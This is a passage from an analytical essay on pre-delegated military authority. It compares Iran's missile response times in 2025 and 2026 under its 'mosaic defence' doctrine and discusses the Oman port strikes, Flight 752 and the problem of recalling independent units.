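The outcome also depends on what happens when the representative has not answered. If a strike must wait for consent, an overloaded ally slows the whole campaign and will come under pressure to agree. If silence counts as consent, the ally formally keeps its red card but can use it only on targets its representative had time to review. An ally could instead set its limits beforehand, for example by refusing to help attack any site that nobody has checked in the past year, but it would then have to trust the dates in the American database.

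## Iran's command, 2025 and 2026: authority given in advance

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel also attacked the people who could order Iran to fire back. They killed supreme leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's long-range missiles. Iran fired its first missiles at Israel about two hours after the attack began. In June 2025, when Israel killed several of Iran's top commanders but not Khamenei, Iran took at least 16 hours to fire its first missiles.

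Iranian officials credit "mosaic defence", a system in which local commanders fight on instructions they already have. If they are right, giving authority in advance saved Iran most of a day, though much else had also changed between the two wars.

### Timing the two responses

Iran's foreign minister and a state-linked newspaper disagree about how long Iran took to respond to Israel's first strikes in 2025. The newspaper, the Tehran Times, gives 17 hours, while the minister, Abbas Araghchi, has said less than 12. Outside researchers' times for the first missiles are closer to the newspaper's figure. Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025), writing for two American research institutes, reported that Iran launched more than 100 drones about six hours after the first strikes and ballistic missiles after about 18. *The 12 Day War, Part II*, on the missile analyst's blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle,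 puts the first two missile waves at 16 and 17 hours. Araghchi's figure fits only if he was counting the drones. *Twelve Days of Inferno*, from the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, puts the drone launch even earlier, at less than three hours after the first strikes.

For 2026, sources from several countries give closely matching times, converted here to GMT. The attack began at 06:15, according to the *Daily Report* (2026) of the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre. Antara, Indonesia's news agency, reported that Chinese reporters in Tehran heard explosions at about 06:20, and an American official quoted by The Times of Israel (2026) put the start at about 06:00. Massa (2026), in *Iran responds to USA and Israel with ballistic missile launches*, timed the first Iranian salvo at 08:10. *A numbers game in the sky*, an opinion article from Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT World, gives the same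 time. The first salvo therefore came between 1 hour 50 minutes and 2 hours 10 minutes after the attack began.

Iran's missiles came eight or nine times sooner in 2026 than in 2025. If the drones of 2025 count as the first response, the response time fell much less, from between three and six hours to two hours. Both intervals include the time crews needed to prepare and fire after receiving orders, so neither measures decision delay alone.

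### How mosaic defence works

The Revolutionary Guards announced the "mosaic defence" doctrine in 2005. They had watched American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans defeat centralised opponents within weeks by striking their leaders, according to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026). General Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided them into 31 commands, one for each province, so that each could keep fighting if others fell, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. The Soufan Center says each command has its own intelligence, weapons stockpile and command system, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia.

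Iran also prepared for the deaths of its leaders. Before the 2026 war, Khamenei reportedly ordered four layers of successors for the posts he personally appointed people to, and told leaders to name up to four replacements each. Annahar's *Iran’s supreme leader’s inner circle mobilizes for war and leadership succession scenarios* reports this, citing The New York Times. Yeni Şafak's *Khamenei prepares succession plan in case of US or Israeli strike*, which summarizes the same reporting, adds that close associates would make decisions if Khamenei died or lost contact.

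The third element is the instructions. On 1 March Araghchi told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

A successor has to learn that the previous commander is dead and needs a working line to the units before giving orders, but a local commander with standing instructions can act without either. The table lists the steps between an attack on Iran and the launch of a missile.

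| Step | June 2025 | What advance arrangements could change |
|---|---|---|
| Report the attack to Tehran | Israel struck communications as well as leaders | A unit with instructions can act without reporting |
| Find someone with authority | The missile force's commanders had gathered in one bunker, and Israel hit it | A successor takes over, or the local commander already has authority |
| Choose targets and the size of the attack | New commanders inherited a plan for a huge salvo | The instructions can settle this beforehand |
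| Send the order to the launch crews | The strike on the bunker also destroyed communications equipment | The crews already have it |
| Bring out the missiles and fire | Israel had blocked tunnels and destroyed launchers | Nothing, unless the launchers moved earlier |

Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle reports that gathering in the bunker was Iran's own contingency plan for a surprise attack, and calls the plan "astonishingly ill-advised". Khamenei named successors to three of the dead commanders the same day. Iran apparently did not publicly name a new commander of the missile force until after the force's first salvo, though the deputy who got the job may have taken charge much earlier.

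Delegation can shorten only the first four steps. If clearing tunnels and setting up launchers took ten of the 16 hours in 2025 (the ten is an invented figure), delegation could have saved at most six hours.

### Did delegation make the difference?

Mosaic defence was about twenty years old in 2025, so the doctrine alone cannot explain why Iran responded slowly that year and quickly the next. In *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), two Brazilian doctoral researchers ask why Iran used it fully only in the second war. They suggest that the first attack surprised Iran and threw its command into chaos, whereas the American build-up before the second gave Iran time to plan. They also point to sanctions and protests, which might explain why the government was desperate but hardly why it launched missiles sooner.

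It is also unclear how far the doctrine covers long-range missiles. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, says it is meant to help provincial Guards units and the Basij resist an invasion. The missiles belong to a separate branch, the Guards' Aerospace Force. A provincial commander who can organise an ambush does not necessarily have the authority to fire a missile at Haifa. The instructions Araghchi described may therefore have been added recently for the missile crews, rather than being part of the old doctrine.

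Prior warning is a strong rival explanation. Talks with the United States had failed, and Iran had put its forces on high alert, according to Ynet's *Khamenei hands Iran's reins to top adviser*. Israel nevertheless claimed tactical surprise. Cicurel, Brody and Havdala (2026), in *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion*, report that the attackers waited for senior leaders to meet and struck in daylight, when Iran would not expect an attack. Both accounts can be true, since Iranian crews could have expected a war that month without knowing the hour it would start.

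Iran's launchers were also better placed in 2026 than in 2025. In June 2025 Israel used drones from a secret base inside Iran to destroy launchers near Tehran. *Iran Update Special Edition* (Parry, Carl and Ganzeveld, 2025) gives this as the likely reason that Iran first replied with drones alone. Two members of the Guards said strikes on missile bases had made it impossible to move missiles quickly to their launchpads (Parry, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025, *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition*). Before the 2026 war Iran had moved launchers to its southern coast and towards Iraq. Those on the coast could explain the quick attacks on American bases across the Gulf. Those near Iraq, which were closer to Israel, are a better explanation for the first salvo, which Massa says went mainly towards Haifa and Beersheba.

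The missile crews may also have come under less attack on the morning of 28 February than at the start of the 2025 war. Alma Center reports that some 200 Israeli aircraft struck about 500 missile and air-defence targets that afternoon, hours after Iran's first salvo. Earlier strikes probably hit some launchers, but in 2025 launchers had been among the first targets.

Iran also tried to simplify its attacks by firing fewer missiles at a time. In 2025 it had planned to fire 1,000 missiles at once, which required many bases to act together. In 2026 each barrage reportedly contained two to four missiles, few enough for one base to fire without waiting for another, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026).

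Central command may have survived better than Araghchi suggested. Khamenei had reportedly chosen the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, as a deputy to command the armed forces if the United States attacked. Later in the war, Iran answered attacks on energy sites, factories and universities by aiming at similar places in Israel and the Gulf. Ynet's *'The fire isn't random'* takes this as a sign that command and control was intact. The choice of targets is good evidence of central direction at that stage, but surviving leaders had had time to restore contact, so it is weak evidence about the first two hours.

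Orders issued beforehand probably helped on the first morning, because Iran still launched missiles even though the attackers had just killed many of the people who would have had to issue new orders. But the warning Iran had, its launcher positions, the sequence of Israeli strikes and the size of the salvos changed at the same time as its command arrangements, and each change could have saved hours. Separating these effects would require records of when the launch crews received their orders and when their missiles were ready, which only Iran has.

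### The strikes on Oman

Oman had mediated between Iran and the United States until the war began. On 1 March two drones hit its port of Duqm, and another attack damaged a tanker off the coast. Ahram Online's *Oman port and tanker hit* (2026) reports that one worker at the port and four crew members were injured. Araghchi said the same day that what had happened in Oman was "not our choice", and that the armed forces had already been told to be careful about their targets. He then explained that units were isolated and acting on general instructions.

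This is a plausible failure of pre-delegation. An instruction to attack ports that support American forces could cover Duqm, and a drone crew might not know that diplomats wanted Oman left alone.

But Araghchi also had reasons to blame the units. He was answering a question about attacks on countries that had served as go-betweens, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026). Calling the strike a local mistake let Iran keep Oman as a mediator without disowning its armed forces or punishing anyone. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still held Iran responsible in *Qatar Strongly Condemns Iranian Attacks on Duqm Port in Oman* (2026).

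Iranian officials then contradicted him. Drones struck Duqm again on 3 March and hit a fuel tank (Argus Media's *Duqm port struck in latest Mideast Gulf drone attack* (2026)). The General Staff of Iran's armed forces denied any attack on Oman, according to a reposted article, Message of Wisdom's *Iran denies attacks on Oman as it warns of US-Israeli ‘false-flag’ ops* (2026). After drones hit fuel tanks at Salalah, Oman's other large port, Iran's wartime headquarters called the incident "suspicious" (Shafaq News' *Iran rejects responsibility for Oman port fuel tank attack* (2026)). Two more drones struck Salalah on 28 March (Airwars (2026)). The next day Oman said that nobody had claimed the attacks and that it was still investigating (Arab News' *Oman says no party has claimed responsibility for attacks on its territory* (2026)).

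If Tehran had invented the story of the isolated units to protect its diplomacy, the General Staff would probably have repeated it. The contradiction suggests that either Araghchi was improvising or the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff were not talking to each other. Events in July make the story less convincing. *Iran risks its most valuable Arab partner over Hormuz* (Sinaiee, 2026) reports that the Guards openly announced a "heavy and surprise attack" on facilities at Duqm that supported the US Navy. By then, at least, they were willing to target the port deliberately. It remains unknown whether a local commander or someone in Tehran chose it in March.

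Similar doubts surround a missile that Turkey intercepted on 4 March and drones that Azerbaijan's government says hit the country the next day. Iran denied both. Experts told RFE/RL that decentralised command makes uncoordinated strikes more likely, but they also mentioned navigation errors, which a tighter chain of command would not prevent.

### Flight 752: firing without permission

Iran had blamed a local operator before. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards air-defence crew near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the plane down.

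In Iran's account, the crew had not realigned their launcher after moving it, so the airliner seemed to be flying in a different direction. The operator took it for a threat and tried to report to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He was under orders not to fire without permission, but he fired anyway. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who led the Aerospace Force until Israel killed him in June 2025, said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

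In June 2021, a forensic team from the government of Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, called Iran's explanation misleading and superficial. The team reported that it had found no evidence of an order from above or of a plan to destroy the airliner, and that the operator had probably acted on his own. But it criticised Iran for concentrating on the last mistakes in the sequence and saying too little about the senior officials who had expected an American attack, left the airspace open to airliners and failed to keep proper control of their air defences.

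The operator had no authority to fire alone, so this was not a case of pre-delegation. It shows that a rule requiring permission to fire can fail when the radio does. Giving him the authority in advance would have made his shot permissible, but it would still have been a mistake. Like Captain Rogers on the Vincennes, he needed to know what the aircraft was. Closing the airspace would have helped even more, because the airliner would not have been there, and senior officials had hours to do it.

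### Small salvos

Units that fire independently struggle to overwhelm a defence, because missiles from different bases must arrive together to use up the interceptors that are ready to fire. Suppose a city's defences can stop ten missiles before reloading. If 40 arrive at once, 30 get through, but if they arrive in groups of four, with time to reload in between, none do. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units would be harder to find but "won't achieve critical mass".

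Iran launched at least 20 barrages at Israel on 28 February but only four in the following 24 hours, and its drones did not arrive with the missiles. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 1, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of launchers and also notes signs of poor coordination.

Cicurel and colleagues instead think that Iran, having learned from 2025, deliberately spread its salvos through the day to keep Israel and the Gulf states under constant pressure. *Smaller volleys, more alerts* (2026) found no agreement among experts on whether Iran changed its firing pattern by choice or because of damage.

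The first day's counts are also too rough to show that Iran's small salvos in 2026 did worse per missile than its opening attack in 2025, though the salvos plainly did less damage at any one moment. In 2025, at least seven missiles or interceptors came down in Tel Aviv from an attack of fewer than 100 missiles, a rate of roughly 7 per cent. In 2026, Massa counted three hits from about 40 missiles, while Cicurel and colleagues estimated that Iran had fired about 60, which puts the rate between 5 and 8 per cent.

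### Calling the units back

Authority was delegated because communication links could be lost, but an order to stop firing has to travel over those same links. Araghchi said that Iran had told its forces to be careful, yet drones hit Duqm again two days later. If these were Iranian drones, the warning may not have reached the crew, the crew may have ignored it, or someone in Tehran may have wanted the attack. Anonymous sources told Iranian opposition media that commanders were having trouble passing on orders, and that some personnel had stopped reporting to their bases for fear of air strikes. Such sources have an interest in making the armed forces look close to collapse, but the fear of air strikes is plausible.

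A crew that receives an order to stop must also decide whether it is genuine. On 1 March hackers, probably American or Israeli, used Iranian news sites and a popular religious calendar app to urge the security forces to disarm. An isolated commander might reasonably suspect that a real ceasefire order was another trick, and would need codes to check it.

According to The Times of Israel's *IRGC generals effectively ruling Iran*, Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, was badly wounded and hard to reach, and power had moved to senior Guards commanders. A ceasefire agreed by diplomats would therefore also have depended on those commanders to pass on the order.

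The evidence from the end of the fighting is more reassuring. The New Arab dates this war from 28 February to 8 April, so most units must eventually have stopped. The surviving commanders had more than five weeks to restore contact, time they would have lacked if a truce had come on the second day. In June 2025, under tighter central control, Iran launched its last wave only minutes before the fighting ended.

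Iran could have given the instructions an expiry date, so that a unit's authority lapsed after, say, two days unless headquarters renewed it. An isolated unit would then stop firing without being told, and a ceasefire would need fewer messages. But the enemy could also stop a unit from firing by jamming the renewal, which would defeat the purpose of the delegation. A government could compromise by letting authority to hit enemy bases continue but having authority to hit anything in a neutral country expire within hours. Under such a rule, a crew that had heard nothing since the first morning would still have had authority to fire at an American air base on 3 March, but not at Duqm.
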